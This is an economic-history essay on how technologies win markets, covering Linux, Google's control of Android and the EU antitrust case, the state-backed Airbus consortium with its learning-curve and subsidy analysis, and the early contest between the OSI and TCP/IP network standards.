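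Linux first had to match Unix, a mature product that Bell Labs had begun developing in 1969, more than two decades before Torvalds started. The POSIX standard specified what volunteers needed to build. In 2000, the research firm Gartner found that large companies were not yet making major commitments to Linux for commercial applications. IBM closed part of the gap by donating technology it had already developed, including a file system that can recover quickly after a crash.

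Linux became one of the most advanced operating systems when companies moved their newest work to it. Around 2000, Intel helped programmers prepare Linux for its next generation of processors and gave them access to test machines. By 2004, IBM was reassigning developers from AIX, its own version of Unix, to Linux. IBM was therefore helping to build the replacement for its own system, and Linux gained developers who might otherwise have kept Unix ahead.

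## Android: open code under one company's control

Android phones run on the Linux kernel, which rival server and chip makers control jointly, but Google controls Android itself. The company bought Android's original developer in 2005 and has led the project since. It publishes the code for free but keeps its own apps proprietary, and it licenses them only to phone makers that accept its terms.

Google's main aim with Android was to protect its search engine, which brings in most of its revenue. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), which announced a fine against Google, the company saw early on that people would move from desktop computers to phones and wanted them to keep using Google Search. Android is therefore a complement to search, as Linux was to IBM's servers. Google sells few phones, and its Pixel range made up at most 5% of new smartphones in 2021, according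 to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in *Appendix E Google agreements with device manufacturers and app developers*.

In November 2007, Google launched the Open Handset Alliance, whose members released Android together. By 2011, the alliance had 84 companies (Mian, Teixeira and Koskivaara, *Open-source software implications in the competitive mobile platforms market*, 2011). It showed phone makers that others supported the system, but it did not give them as much control as Google. Google does most of the development and decides which code to accept and when to release it (Android Authority, *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private*, 2025).

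### One phone maker's choice

A phone maker can download Android's public code, the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), and use it for free. The project's Apache 2.0 licence lets the company change the code and keep the changes private, as Samsung can with One UI. The kernel is under Linux's copyleft licence, so the company must publish its changes to that part.

This gives the company a working phone, but without Gmail, Google Maps, YouTube or the Play Store, Google's app shop. The phone also lacks Google Play Services, a background program that many apps need for functions such as notifications. Phone makers told the European Commission that the Play Store was a "must-have", partly because users cannot lawfully download it themselves.

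To get these apps, the company has to sign a series of agreements, which the CMA describes in *Appendix C* of its 2025 decision on Google.

| Agreement | What the phone maker does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility commitment | Keeps its phones compatible with a baseline version of Android | The Android name, and the right to apply for Google's apps |
| App licence | Pays a fee per phone and puts the Play Store, Gmail, Maps and YouTube on the home screen | Google's main apps |
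| Search and Chrome licences | Nothing | The right to install Google Search and the Chrome browser for free |
| Placement agreement | Puts Google Search, or both Search and Chrome, on the home screen | A payment per phone |
| Revenue-sharing agreement | Promotes more Google apps, for example by making Chrome the default browser | A share of Google's revenue from the phone |

The CMA keeps the amounts confidential, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the app licence costs £10 per phone, the placement agreement pays £10 and revenue sharing pays £6. A company that sells a million phones then pays Google £10 million and receives £16 million. On balance, Google is paying the company to use Android, even though the code is free. The CMA found this pattern at all five phone makers it examined, which accounted for about 75% of Android smartphones in Britain in 2024. Each recovered at least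 its licence fee through placement payments and earned more from revenue sharing.

If the company sells a fork, meaning its own incompatible version, it keeps the code but loses the Android name, Google's apps and these payments. Until 2018, Google's anti-fragmentation agreements also barred any company that installed Google's apps from selling even one device with an unapproved version of Android. A company with twenty models could not try a fork on one without losing Google's apps on the other nineteen. The European Commission found evidence that these agreements stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's fork.

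Huawei's experience shows how much the apps matter even without such a ban. In May 2019, the US government restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, so its new phones could use AOSP but not Google's apps. The research firm Canalys estimated that Huawei's shipments in the second quarter of 2020 were 27% lower than a year earlier outside China but 8% higher in China, where Android phones come without Google's apps anyway. Patriotic buying in China and the pandemic may account for some of this difference.

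### Whom Android displaced

Android took over from other phone systems within a few years. The table shows Gartner's estimates of each system's share of smartphone sales worldwide.

| | 2009 | 2010 | Late 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 3.9% | 22.7% | 81.7% |
| Symbian (mainly Nokia) | 46.9% | 37.6% | about 0% |
| BlackBerry | 19.9% | 16.0% | under 0.1% |
| Apple | 14.4% | 15.7% | 17.9% |
| Microsoft | 8.7% | 4.2% | 0.3% |

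Symbian, like Unix on servers, lost market share before its sales fell. Gartner estimated that sales of Symbian phones grew from 81 million in 2009 to 112 million in 2010, but the market grew much faster.

Making Windows free for phone makers did not save it. Microsoft charged them for Windows until 2014, when it dropped the fee for small devices. By then Android had far more users, so app developers had little reason to write for Windows. BlackBerry gave up some of its independence in 2015, when it began selling an Android phone.

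Apple kept its system closed and used it only on its own phones, but so did BlackBerry, so this alone can't explain why Apple survived. But Apple had many apps and customers willing to pay more. The European Commission noted that people who switch from Android to Apple may lose apps and data and have to learn a new system, and that people also choose phones for their hardware and brand. In the illustrative tipping model, such differences in taste can keep two technologies in the market. Developers also make the market less likely to tip to one system by writing the most popular apps for both.

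Google had less reason to displace Apple than to displace a rival search engine. Google shares revenue with Apple, and Apple's devices use Google Search by default, so a person who switches from Android to an iPhone will probably still see Google's search advertising.

### Many phones, little of the profit

About 80% of smart mobile devices ran Android in 2018, both in Europe and worldwide, according to the European Commission. In July 2026, the Commission reported that 60% of EU users had an Android device (European Commission, 2026). The first figure counts devices and the second counts users, so Android's share may not have fallen by 20 points. In Britain, the CMA (2025) found that Apple and Google together still have almost the whole market.

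Android phone makers earn much less of the profit than Apple does. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that Apple shipped 18% of the world's smartphones in 2022 but took 48% of the revenue and 85% of the operating profit. Other companies, nearly all using Android, shipped 82% of the phones and shared 15% of the profit. Apple therefore earned about 26 times as much profit per phone as its competitors.

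These estimates cover phone sales, so they leave out most of what Google gains from Android. The Play Store brought in billions of dollars a year by 2018, and Google also earned money when Android users clicked on search ads. Android phone makers won most of the customers, but much of the profit went to Apple, whose rival system was closed, and to Google, which sold complements to Android.

### Open systems without Google's apps

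Android had an open rival in Symbian, which was the market leader when Nokia announced in 2008 that it would hand the system to a non-profit foundation. Symbian's code became open in 2010. The Symbian Foundation had a huge installed base and the support of other phone makers and network operators, but it depended heavily on Nokia, and even more so after Samsung and Sony Ericsson turned to Android in 2010.

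In 2011, Nokia's new chief executive, Stephen Elop, chose Windows as the company's main smartphone system. Mian and colleagues recount that Nokia also withdrew Symbian's source code and described Symbian on its website as "Not open-source, just open for business". Symbian's foundation could not keep the system open once Nokia, its main sponsor, lost interest.

Nokia had a second open system, Maemo, based on Linux. Mian and colleagues counted 151 open-source software packages in Maemo, 108 in Android and 28 in Apple's system, yet Maemo was the least successful of the three. In 2008, Nokia tried to solve the shortage of apps by buying Trolltech for $153 million. Trolltech's Qt toolkit let developers write an app once and adapt it quickly for both Symbian and Maemo. In 2010, Nokia and Intel combined Maemo with an Intel project to form MeeGo, but Nokia switched to Windows before it had sold any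 MeeGo phones.

The LiMo Foundation's approach was closer than Android's to how server companies share Linux. Motorola, Samsung, Vodafone, NTT DoCoMo and others formed the foundation in 2007 to share the cost of a Linux system for phones. But its members built their own interfaces on top, and LiMo never had a common app store comparable to Apple's or Google's, so outside developers did not get one large group of customers.

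LiMo and Intel moved on to Tizen in 2011, with Samsung as its main backer. Samsung had money, factories and shops around the world, but its best-selling phones ran Android, so developers had little reason to write for Tizen as well. Samsung launched its first Tizen phone in India in 2015 and later stopped making Tizen phones. It still uses the system in televisions, where most people need only a few video apps.

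Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, tried to avoid the app problem by designing Firefox OS to run apps written in the same languages as websites. The first phones went on sale in 2013 with support from network operators such as Telefónica. Developers already knew the languages, but the makers of some apps that phone buyers wanted, including WhatsApp, had not adapted them for the system. Mozilla announced in December 2015 that it would stop offering Firefox OS phones through operators.

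### Europe's case against Google

In March 2013, FairSearch, an association that included rival search companies, complained to the European Commission about Google's mobile business. In July 2018, the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for requiring phone makers to install Search and Chrome if they wanted the Play Store, paying some companies not to install rival search apps, and using the anti-fragmentation agreements to keep forks off the market. The Commission did not object to open-source development or to Android as such.

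The Commission argued that people tend to keep the apps that come with their phone. In 2016, Android phones came with Google's search engine, and their users made more than 95% of their searches with it. Windows phones came with Microsoft's Bing, and their users made less than 25% of their searches with Google and most of the rest with Bing. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of pre-installation, because people who bought Windows phones may have already preferred Microsoft's products. But such a preference would have to be very strong to explain a gap of 70 points.

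Google defended the anti-fragmentation agreements as a way to keep Android compatible. Developers want to write one version of an app that works on every Android phone. If each phone maker changes the system in its own way, developers have to test many versions or ignore some phones, and users get fewer reliable apps. In *European Commission Issues Problematic Antitrust Decision Against Android* (2018), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which later supported Google in court, likewise described the agreements as a way to keep Android stable.

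This is a real problem, and other open-source companies also try to prevent it. Simcoe and Watson, whose work Google funded, point out that Red Hat withdraws its trademarks and support from customers who create an incompatible fork. They also note that Google was itself criticised for forking the Java programming platform when it created Android.

The Commission replied that Google could have set technical rules for the phones that carried its apps without restricting what else a phone maker sold. It also found no credible evidence that forks would malfunction or fail to run apps. The first point is more convincing, because a developer who wants an app to work on Samsung's Android phones gains little from a rule that stops Samsung from selling a separate phone without Google's apps or the Android name.

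Google also argued that it needed the pre-installation rules to pay for Android. It described them as phone makers' payment in kind for its free software (Batchelor, Terra and Leshev, 2026, *Google Android, the Final Chapter*). The Commission answered that the Play Store and search advertising would have brought in plenty of money without the rules.

In September 2022, the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision but reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. It rejected the Commission's finding on one type of exclusivity payment, which covered a company's whole range of phones. PPC Land reports that the court found the Commission had made four errors in its reasoning on this point and violated Google's right to defend itself.

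Google lost its final appeal on 2 July 2026, when the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) upheld the reduced fine. The court's summary of the judgment, *Google Android* (2026), states that the anti-fragmentation agreements were liable to limit the market for incompatible versions and so strengthen Google's position. The judges did not require the Commission to work out what would have happened without the agreements. The ruling therefore establishes that Google restricted forks unlawfully, but leaves open whether Fire OS or any other fork would otherwise have succeeded.

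The ruling did not stop Google from withholding its proprietary programming interfaces from forks, which makes it harder for them to run apps that depend on Google Play Services. The judges treated this policy as lawful in itself, although it made the agreements more harmful to forks, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

After the 2018 decision, Google began licensing Search and Chrome separately from its other apps in Europe, and it let companies that used its apps also sell forks there. No fork has since become a major competitor in Europe, which suggests that the lack of apps and payments was a serious obstacle even without the ban.

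### Less public development since 2025

In March 2025, Google decided to move all Android development to its private version of the code. It had already developed most of Android there but had worked on some parts, such as Bluetooth, in public. Android Authority reports that Google wanted to stop spending time reconciling the two versions. Companies that license Google's apps also get access to the private version, while everyone else has to wait for the public release.

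That wait grew longer in 2026. Google used to release the source code within days of most updates, four times a year, but it cut this to twice a year (Android Authority, *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year*, 2026). Google argues that the change simplifies development and makes the code more stable, and it still publishes security fixes every month. Its December 2026 release was the first full one since June and included changes from two updates. Keverenge expects the next in mid-2027 (*Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code*, 2026).

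Google has also made it harder to build other versions of Android for its own phones. The developers of the fork CalyxOS discovered that Google had left out the code specific to recent Pixel models when it released Android 16 in June 2025 (Holwerda, 2025, *Rumour*). By August 2026, developers reportedly had to request Pixel driver code through an online form and sometimes waited weeks for it (Keverenge, 2026, *Google is making it harder to build custom ROMs for Pixel phones*).

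Google now also requires app developers to verify their identity, even if they distribute their apps outside the Play Store. The rule took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026, and Google will start to extend it worldwide in January 2027. It applies to devices that Google has certified, so a fork without Google's apps can avoid it.

Google defends the rule as a security measure. Writing for the company in *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) reported that Google had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources (apps installed from outside an official store) than on Google Play. This difference is a good reason to worry about sideloading, but it does not show how much malware the identity checks will prevent.

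The campaign Keep Android Open overstates Google's restriction when it argues that nobody will be able to develop Android apps without first registering with the company. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without official identification or a fee, according to Google (2026), and users can still install unverified apps from a computer or through a special setting. But the setting requires them to restart the phone and wait 24 hours, according to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). Most people will probably not go to this trouble for an unfamiliar app.

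Open code has not given competitors equal access to Android phones either. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to let rival AI services use 11 Android features on the same terms as its own. For example, users will be able to call up a rival assistant by voice, as they can with "Hey Google". A competitor could already have added voice activation to its own fork of Android, but that would not have reached people who use phones with Google's apps.

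### A sponsor that used openness to win

Android's success is better evidence that sponsorship helps a technology win than that openness does. Symbian, MeeGo, LiMo, Tizen and Firefox OS were all open to some degree, and some had rich sponsors, but none had Google's combination of money, apps and a system that many phone makers wanted to sell. Google could afford to give the system away and pay companies to promote its apps because it earned the money back from search.

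Openness probably helped Google persuade those companies. They could adapt the system to their own phones, and if Google raised its prices, they could at least continue from the last public code. Microsoft could not offer this protection with Windows, and it failed despite being rich and experienced. But its redesigned phone system, Windows Phone, only arrived in late 2010, when Android was already growing fast, so we can't tell from Microsoft's failure how much openness mattered.

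The public code still limits Google's power, because Amazon, Huawei and small groups of volunteers can build on it without Google's permission. But they have to replace Google's apps themselves, and they now receive most new features months after the phone makers that signed Google's agreements do. Unlike the companies that write Linux together, they have little influence over what Google develops next.

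## Airbus: governments pooling their aircraft industries

European aircraft makers in the 1960s had no business comparable to Google's search, whose profits could pay for Android, and a new airliner could cost more than any of them could afford to lose. Several governments therefore paid them to develop airliners together, creating Airbus. Its planes are as closed as Boeing's, so its success is not evidence for openness. But it is a good test of shared development costs and public money as ways to challenge a dominant company.

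### Why a new aircraft maker needs patience

An aircraft maker spends heavily on design before it sells anything, and its first planes usually cost more to build than airlines will pay for them. Costs then fall as workers gain experience. Suppose the first plane costs $200 million to build and the cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles:

cost of plane number n = $200 million × n^(−0.32)

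The second plane costs $160 million to build, the fourth $128 million, the 64th $52 million and the 256th $34 million. If each plane sells for $50 million, the maker loses money on each of the first 74, for a total loss of about $1.6 billion. Development costs another $1.5 billion, so the maker is $3.1 billion short before any plane sells for more than it cost to build. It breaks even after about 320 planes, ignoring interest.

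The first plane's cost is invented, but the price and development cost come from *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988), which used them for Airbus's A300 and Boeing's 767. The paper assumed slower learning, with costs falling by about 13% each time cumulative output doubled. The US Commerce Department, working with the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, estimated a 19% fall per doubling for a hypothetical airliner after the fiftieth plane, and a larger fall before that.

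A latecomer is in a worse position. In the example, a rival that has already built 320 planes can build the next for about $31 million. If the rival cuts its price to $40 million, it still earns $9 million per plane, but the latecomer now has to sell about 590 planes to break even.

No European country could provide that many sales alone. Airlines worldwide took only 48 A300s and 767s in 1984, so 320 planes was almost seven years' demand for both companies combined. From 1958 to 1970, European companies delivered 664 of the 3,943 large jets in Baldwin and Krugman's count, split among six models. Boeing delivered 831 of a single model, the 727, in eight years. Each European factory therefore stopped much earlier on the learning curve than Boeing did.

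Investors also have to wait a long time for their money. At 8% annual interest, $1 invested today has to return $4.66 after 20 years. Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, 20 years after its launch, according to American Compass (2023), a think tank that favours industrial policy.

### What the partners pooled

In 1965, the French, British and German governments set up a working group on a wide-body (two-aisle) airliner. Two years later, they agreed to pay its entire development cost, as Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* recounts. No private investors were ready to finance a direct competitor to Boeing, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*.

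Britain's government withdrew in 1969, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed to build the wings. French and German companies founded Airbus Industrie in 1970, a Spanish company soon joined them, and Britain became a full partner in 1979.

The governments' main contribution was launch aid, a loan that the company repays through a royalty on each plane it sells. Suppose a government lends $600 million and the royalty is $2 million per plane. After 300 sales the government has its money back, and later royalties serve as interest. But if the company sells only 100 planes, the government gets $200 million and loses the rest. Baldwin and Krugman observe that such a loan, though called debt, closely resembles a shareholder's investment because the lender shares the risk of failure. Launch aid had totaled more than $22 billion by 2018, according to American Compass.

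The partners divided the manufacturing by country. On the A300, French factories made the cockpit, control systems and part of the fuselage, and German factories made other fuselage sections. Britain supplied the wings, the Netherlands supplied the wings' moving parts, and Spain supplied the horizontal tail. Workers in Toulouse, in southern France, assembled the planes.

This arrangement gave each government jobs in return for its money, and it also moved workers along the learning curve faster. A single group of British workers built the wings for every A300, so they gained experience from sales to all countries. Under the old system, each country's workers had learned only from building their national jet.

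Airbus Industrie sold and supported the planes, so an airline dealt with one seller instead of five. But the companies behind it remained separate, and each was both an owner and a supplier. A partner could gain by charging more for its own parts even if this made the whole plane less competitive. The partners didn't merge their Airbus businesses into a single company until 2001.

### From unsold planes to Eastern Airlines

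The A300 entered service in 1974 and sold poorly for years. The table gives Baldwin and Krugman's figures for deliveries.

| | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A300 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 16 | 15 | 24 | 40 | 45 | 46 | 21 | 19 |
| Boeing 767 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 20 | 55 | 29 |

At this pace, the maker in the learning-curve example would have lost money on every plane until 1979. Boeing delivered 75 of its 767s in two years. In 1976 and early 1977, Airbus won almost no new orders, and finished planes stood in Toulouse without buyers.

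Airbus's breakthrough came from Eastern Airlines, one of the largest American carriers. In 1977, Airbus lent Eastern four A300s for six months without charging for the planes. The A300 had two engines, while the American wide-bodies had three or four, and Eastern found that the A300 used much less fuel. The airline ordered 23 in 1978.

The free trial was a form of penetration pricing, since Airbus gave up revenue at first to win later sales. Airlines also doubted that a new European company would still be there to supply spare parts in fifteen years. A lower price could not address that doubt, but the trial did, because other airlines could see that an experienced American carrier had accepted the risk.

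Airbus also benefited from a gap in the market. Until the 767 arrived in 1982, no other plane combined the A300's size and range. Works in Progress attributes Airbus's success above all to its attention to customers. This fits the Eastern deal, but Airbus could afford to court customers for so long only because governments covered its losses.

### One cockpit for several planes

Airbus introduced the A320, a smaller plane with one aisle, in 1988. It was the first airliner with fully digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. Airbus then gave its larger A330 and A340 nearly the same cockpit and programmed them to handle similarly. A pilot who flies one of these planes needs only a short course to fly another.

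Suppose an airline wants to move 100 of its A320 pilots to a larger plane. If training for the A330 takes 15 fewer days than training for a Boeing, choosing Airbus saves 1,500 days of pilots' time. The saving is greater for an airline with more Airbus pilots, so each sale makes the next one to the same customer easier.

This is the nearest thing to a network effect in the Airbus case, but most of the benefit stays within one airline and works more like a switching cost. Other airlines' choices matter less, though they enlarge the pool of trained pilots and mechanics and make used planes easier to sell. Baldwin and Krugman's model omits these effects because it assumes that an airline's gain from another A300 depends only on its own fleet.

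Airlines can also fly both companies' planes, and many do, because the planes use the same airports and carry the same passengers. So the market has not tipped to one company as a market with strong network effects might. It has few producers mainly because of development costs and learning curves. Baldwin and Krugman concluded that the world market never supported more than two makers of closely competing planes, and perhaps only one without government help.

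### Whom Airbus displaced

Airbus's clearest effect was on Europe's own aircraft programmes. By 1984, its A300 and A310 made up 48 of the 76 large jets that European companies delivered. The partners stopped developing national rivals to these jets and put the same factories and engineers to work on Airbus planes.

Most of the national jets had failed for reasons other than competition from Airbus, though, so Airbus absorbed industries whose products were already selling poorly. Baldwin and Krugman count only ten deliveries each for France's Mercure and West Germany's VFW-614. Airlines preferred cheap propeller planes to the VFW-614 on short routes, and the programme collapsed when state aid ended in 1977.

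Two American companies also left the market. Lockheed's L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 were so alike that they competed for the same customers, and both lost money. By the end of 1978 the two companies had delivered 420 of these planes, while Airbus had delivered 57 A300s, so the two American companies did most of the damage to each other. Lockheed gave up on airliners in the early 1980s.

McDonnell Douglas lasted until Boeing took it over in 1997, so Airbus had more time to hurt it. Seabright notes in *National and European Champions* that economists disagree on whether the company could have survived without Airbus. He doubts that the US Justice Department would have let Boeing buy it if Airbus had not been a competitor.

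Boeing lost much of its market share but stayed in business. In the early 1990s it still had more than half of the market, while Airbus had about a third. Airbus first delivered more planes than Boeing in 2003. In October 2026, Airbus delivered 74 planes and took 202 orders before cancellations (Orient Aviation, *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October*, 2026), while Boeing delivered 46 planes and took 165 orders (CAPA, *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 46 deliveries for Oct-2026*, 2026).

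In the first ten months of 2026, Airbus delivered 621 planes and received 1,305 orders after cancellations. It needed a record 160 deliveries in December to reach its target of 870 for the year, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026). Airbus received orders twice as fast as it delivered planes, so its output depends more on its factories than on demand.

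Deliveries are a poor guide to revenue, because a large long-range plane sells for several times as much as an A320. The technological lead has shifted between Airbus and its rivals more than once. Airbus was ahead with fly-by-wire controls, and Boeing and McDonnell Douglas chose to respond to the A320 with better technology a few years later rather than copy it directly. Boeing then took the lead in building large airliners mostly from carbon-fibre composites with the 787, and Airbus followed with the A350.

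### Did the subsidy pay off?

Baldwin and Krugman simulated competition between the A300 and the 767 to estimate who gained from the subsidy. They treated the two planes as identical and chose costs that reproduced the 1984 price and market shares. This required setting Airbus's production costs 17% higher than Boeing's for the same number of planes. They then removed Airbus from the simulation and let Boeing set prices as a monopolist.

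The table gives the estimated effect of Airbus's entry in billions of 1974 dollars, using a 5% discount rate and assuming that airlines would otherwise have waited for the 767. The figures for buyers include lower prices and earlier access to the planes.

| | Gain to buyers | Loss to taxpayers or Boeing | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.43 | 1.47 (subsidy) | −0.04 |
| United States | 2.30 | 5.28 (Boeing's profit) | −2.98 |
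| Rest of the world | 1.81 | 0 | +1.81 |

Europe roughly broke even, and the world as a whole lost about $1.2 billion. Without Airbus, the 767 would have cost roughly a third more. The estimated subsidy was much smaller than the $10–12 billion Boeing sometimes suggested.

The result for Europe depends heavily on how much demand falls when prices rise, which Baldwin and Krugman could not measure directly. In the main version, a 1% price increase reduces sales by 2%. If sales fall by only 1.57%, the subsidy costs $0.3 billion and European buyers gain almost $2 billion. If sales fall by 2.5%, the subsidy costs about $2 billion and buyers gain only about $1 billion.

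Two economists criticised the study in comments published with it. Richard Harris objected that it assumed Boeing received no subsidy, although American military contracts may have helped pay for its research. Catherine Mann argued that McDonnell Douglas might have entered the market if Airbus had not, so buyers might have had competition anyway. She also pointed out that a company carries experience from one model to the next. This last point matters most for judging Airbus, because a loss on the A300 could still have been a good investment if it made the A320 cheaper to develop.

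In 1995, Damien Neven and Paul Seabright studied the whole range of Airbus planes and estimated that Airbus would probably earn a comfortable return on the public money that launched it, mostly at the expense of Boeing's profits. They expected buyers to gain little, because splitting production among companies wasted economies of scale and Airbus weakened McDonnell Douglas. A decade later, Seabright wrote that events seemed to confirm the estimate, but that the accounts needed for a rigorous answer weren't available.

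Subsidies did affect prices. In *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, Irwin and Pavcnik (2001) estimated demand for wide-body aircraft and studied a 1992 agreement in which the United States and Europe limited their support for aircraft makers. They found that prices rose by about 3.7% after the agreement, which is consistent with a 5% increase in the cost of making each plane.

They also simulated the effect of the A380, a very large plane Airbus was then developing. They found that it could take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range market from Boeing's 747, but would take even more from Airbus's own wide-bodies. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 after delivering 251. Governments shared the loss because Airbus's repayments to them depended on sales.

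### The subsidy disputes

The United States challenged European support for Airbus at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in October 2004, according to the British government's summary *Trade dispute DS316* (2022). The complaint listed more than 300 subsidies over almost forty years, according to ASIL's *The WTO EC*, a legal overview of the case. The EU began its own case over American support for Boeing in June 2005 (*Trade dispute DS353*, 2022).

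In 2011, the WTO's appeal judges ruled that launch aid for every Airbus family from the A300 to the A380 had seriously harmed American interests, according to a WTO summary that beSpacific reproduces. In 2018, they found that the EU had still not complied. ADS's *WTO reports on EU compliance in commercial aircraft dispute* says the second ruling concerned Boeing's lost sales of twin-aisle and very large planes.

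The WTO also ruled against American support, including research funding from NASA and the Pentagon. By 2019, according to a US government statement quoted by Third World Network, the only American measure still in breach was a Washington state tax break worth about $100 million a year.

These rulings establish that Boeing lost sales because of launch aid, but not that European taxpayers lost money. A loan on better terms than a bank would offer can count as a subsidy even if the company repays it in full.

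The WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019, and it allowed the EU to put tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year later. The journalist Blenkinsop reports that the tariffs affected cheese, tobacco and spirits makers, among others. In June 2021, the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years. They extended the suspension indefinitely in summer 2026, according to GDN Online. MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026) dates the EU's formal step to July.

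A new loan has already put the truce at risk. In June 2026, the EU's European Investment Bank agreed to lend Airbus €3 billion ($3.4 billion) for research and development. Boeing asked the US government to demand to see the loan's terms, and the bank called it "a normal loan, carrying interest", according to Reuters' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*.

In October, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, warned that the loan might violate the truce (Rogelberg, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, 2026). The EU rejected the accusation (Naharnet, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*, 2026). If the loan carries ordinary commercial terms, Airbus would have to repay it even if its next plane failed. Launch aid carried no such obligation, which was its most important feature for the A300.

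### Joint projects that failed

European governments used similar methods on other projects with much worse results. Britain and France signed a treaty in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound. The treaty had no exit clause, and when a new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, it feared that France would sue.

Concorde therefore had patient funding, but few airlines wanted it. It burned a lot of fuel for each of its roughly 100 passengers, and noise rules limited where it could fly. Seabright adds that it was poorly designed for comfort and that engineers, not customers, drove the project. Only 14 planes went to airlines, and both airlines were owned by the governments that had paid for Concorde. In the earlier learning-curve example, the fourteenth plane still costs $86 million to build, far more than its price.

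Siemens of West Germany, Philips of the Netherlands and CII of France formed Unidata in 1973 to develop a shared range of computers that could compete with IBM's. The venture failed because its partners had other options. In 1975, the French government decided to merge CII with a company partly owned by Honeywell, an American computer maker, and Unidata broke up. Unlike Airbus, Unidata also had to win over customers whose programs were written for IBM's machines and might have to be rewritten for a new computer.

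The Europa rocket suffered from weak management. Britain built the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, much as the Airbus partners divided the A300. But each government supervised its own contractors, and the joint organisation had little power to make the stages work together. The British stage performed well, yet no Europa put a satellite into orbit, and the governments cancelled the programme in 1973. Largely the same countries backed its successor, Ariane, but the French space agency managed the development. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight in 1979.

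Airbus had a product that airlines outside the partner countries wanted, partners who stayed together, and one organisation responsible for the whole plane. Each failed project lacked at least one of these. Four cases are too few to tell which mattered most, but a fairly close comparison, between the Europa and Ariane rockets, suggests that management can decide the outcome even when the countries and the goal stay the same.

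Patient government funding helped both Airbus and Concorde survive, so it can't explain why only Airbus succeeded. In early 1977, a minister looking at order books would have seen almost no demand for either the A300 or Concorde. Better evidence came from airlines that had no national reason to buy either plane. Eastern tried the A300 and ordered more, whereas the large American airlines had given up their Concorde options in 1973.

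Seabright finds no evidence that politicians are worse than private investors at choosing projects, but argues they are much worse at ending the ones that fail. Their reluctance to end projects may have helped Airbus, since airlines and rivals could believe that it would stay in the market. In most industries this reluctance does more harm, because much productivity growth comes from better businesses replacing weaker ones.

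He considers aircraft unusually suited to this kind of support. Development costs are high, production costs fall with scale, and airlines' needs are fairly easy to specify, such as carrying a given number of people a given distance on as little fuel as possible. A company with steady funding can work towards that goal for a decade. Computers changed too quickly for such a plan, and an "Airbus of AI" would face the same difficulty if developers could not predict what their customers will need.

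## Internet protocols, Ethernet, cloud software and GPU programming

Some of the governments that paid for Airbus also backed a joint plan for connecting computers, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). It lost to TCP/IP, the rules the internet now runs on. Both were open standards, so openness can't explain the result. Three other contests, over local networks, cloud computing and chip programming, help separate the effects of having many suppliers, a complete product, or a single owner who keeps investing.

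### Working software against an official standard

A network protocol is a set of rules that computers follow to exchange data. In the 1970s, IBM, Honeywell and other computer makers each had their own protocols, so a company with machines from several makers could not easily connect them. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn, whose work the US Defense Department funded, published the basis of TCP/IP in 1974. OSI began in 1977 at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* recounts that the British computer industry proposed it, with French and American support, partly to create competition for IBM and the telephone monopolies.

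By the mid-1980s, OSI had the support of major computer companies, telephone companies and governments on three continents. Almost every government outside the United States opposed adopting the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology, according to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). Even the US government required its agencies to specify OSI when they bought network products, and began enforcing the rule in August 1990 (*GOSIP overview*).

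But OSI's committees were slow to agree on what companies should build. Telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection before sending data, as in a phone call, while computer scientists wanted to send each piece separately, like a letter. The committees included both designs, and adopted five versions of the protocol for carrying data between computers. Maathuis and Smit, in *The Battle Between Standards*, quote a trade magazine's 1987 estimate that a complete test of one such protocol would take 100 million scenarios.

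A small group of researchers, funded mainly by the US Defense Department, developed TCP/IP. The department also paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983, it stopped supporting the older protocol on its ARPANET network, so its contractors had to switch. By the time the basic OSI model was published as an international standard in 1984, ARPANET's users were already on TCP/IP. In 1985, the US National Science Foundation required universities to use TCP/IP if they wanted its money for an internet connection.

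Both sides had government support but used it differently. The American research agencies paid for working software and a network to use it on. The purchasing rule required agencies to buy OSI products before suppliers had much to sell. History of Computer Communications reports that the shortage of OSI products and the confusing range of options led federal buyers to choose proven TCP/IP products instead. According to observers cited by Tech Monitor, agencies left most of the OSI technology they bought in its wrapping. The government dropped the requirement in 1995 (NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995)).

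The few available figures show that OSI was well behind before then. In multinational companies' networks, TCP/IP carried 15% of traffic in 1989 and an estimated 18% in 1991, while OSI's share rose from 2% to 4%. The remaining 78% in 1991 used neither, so both were still small compared with older systems such as IBM's. The number of countries using OSI rose from 25 in April 1992 to 31 in January 1993 and then stopped growing, while the internet had reached 62 countries by 1993.

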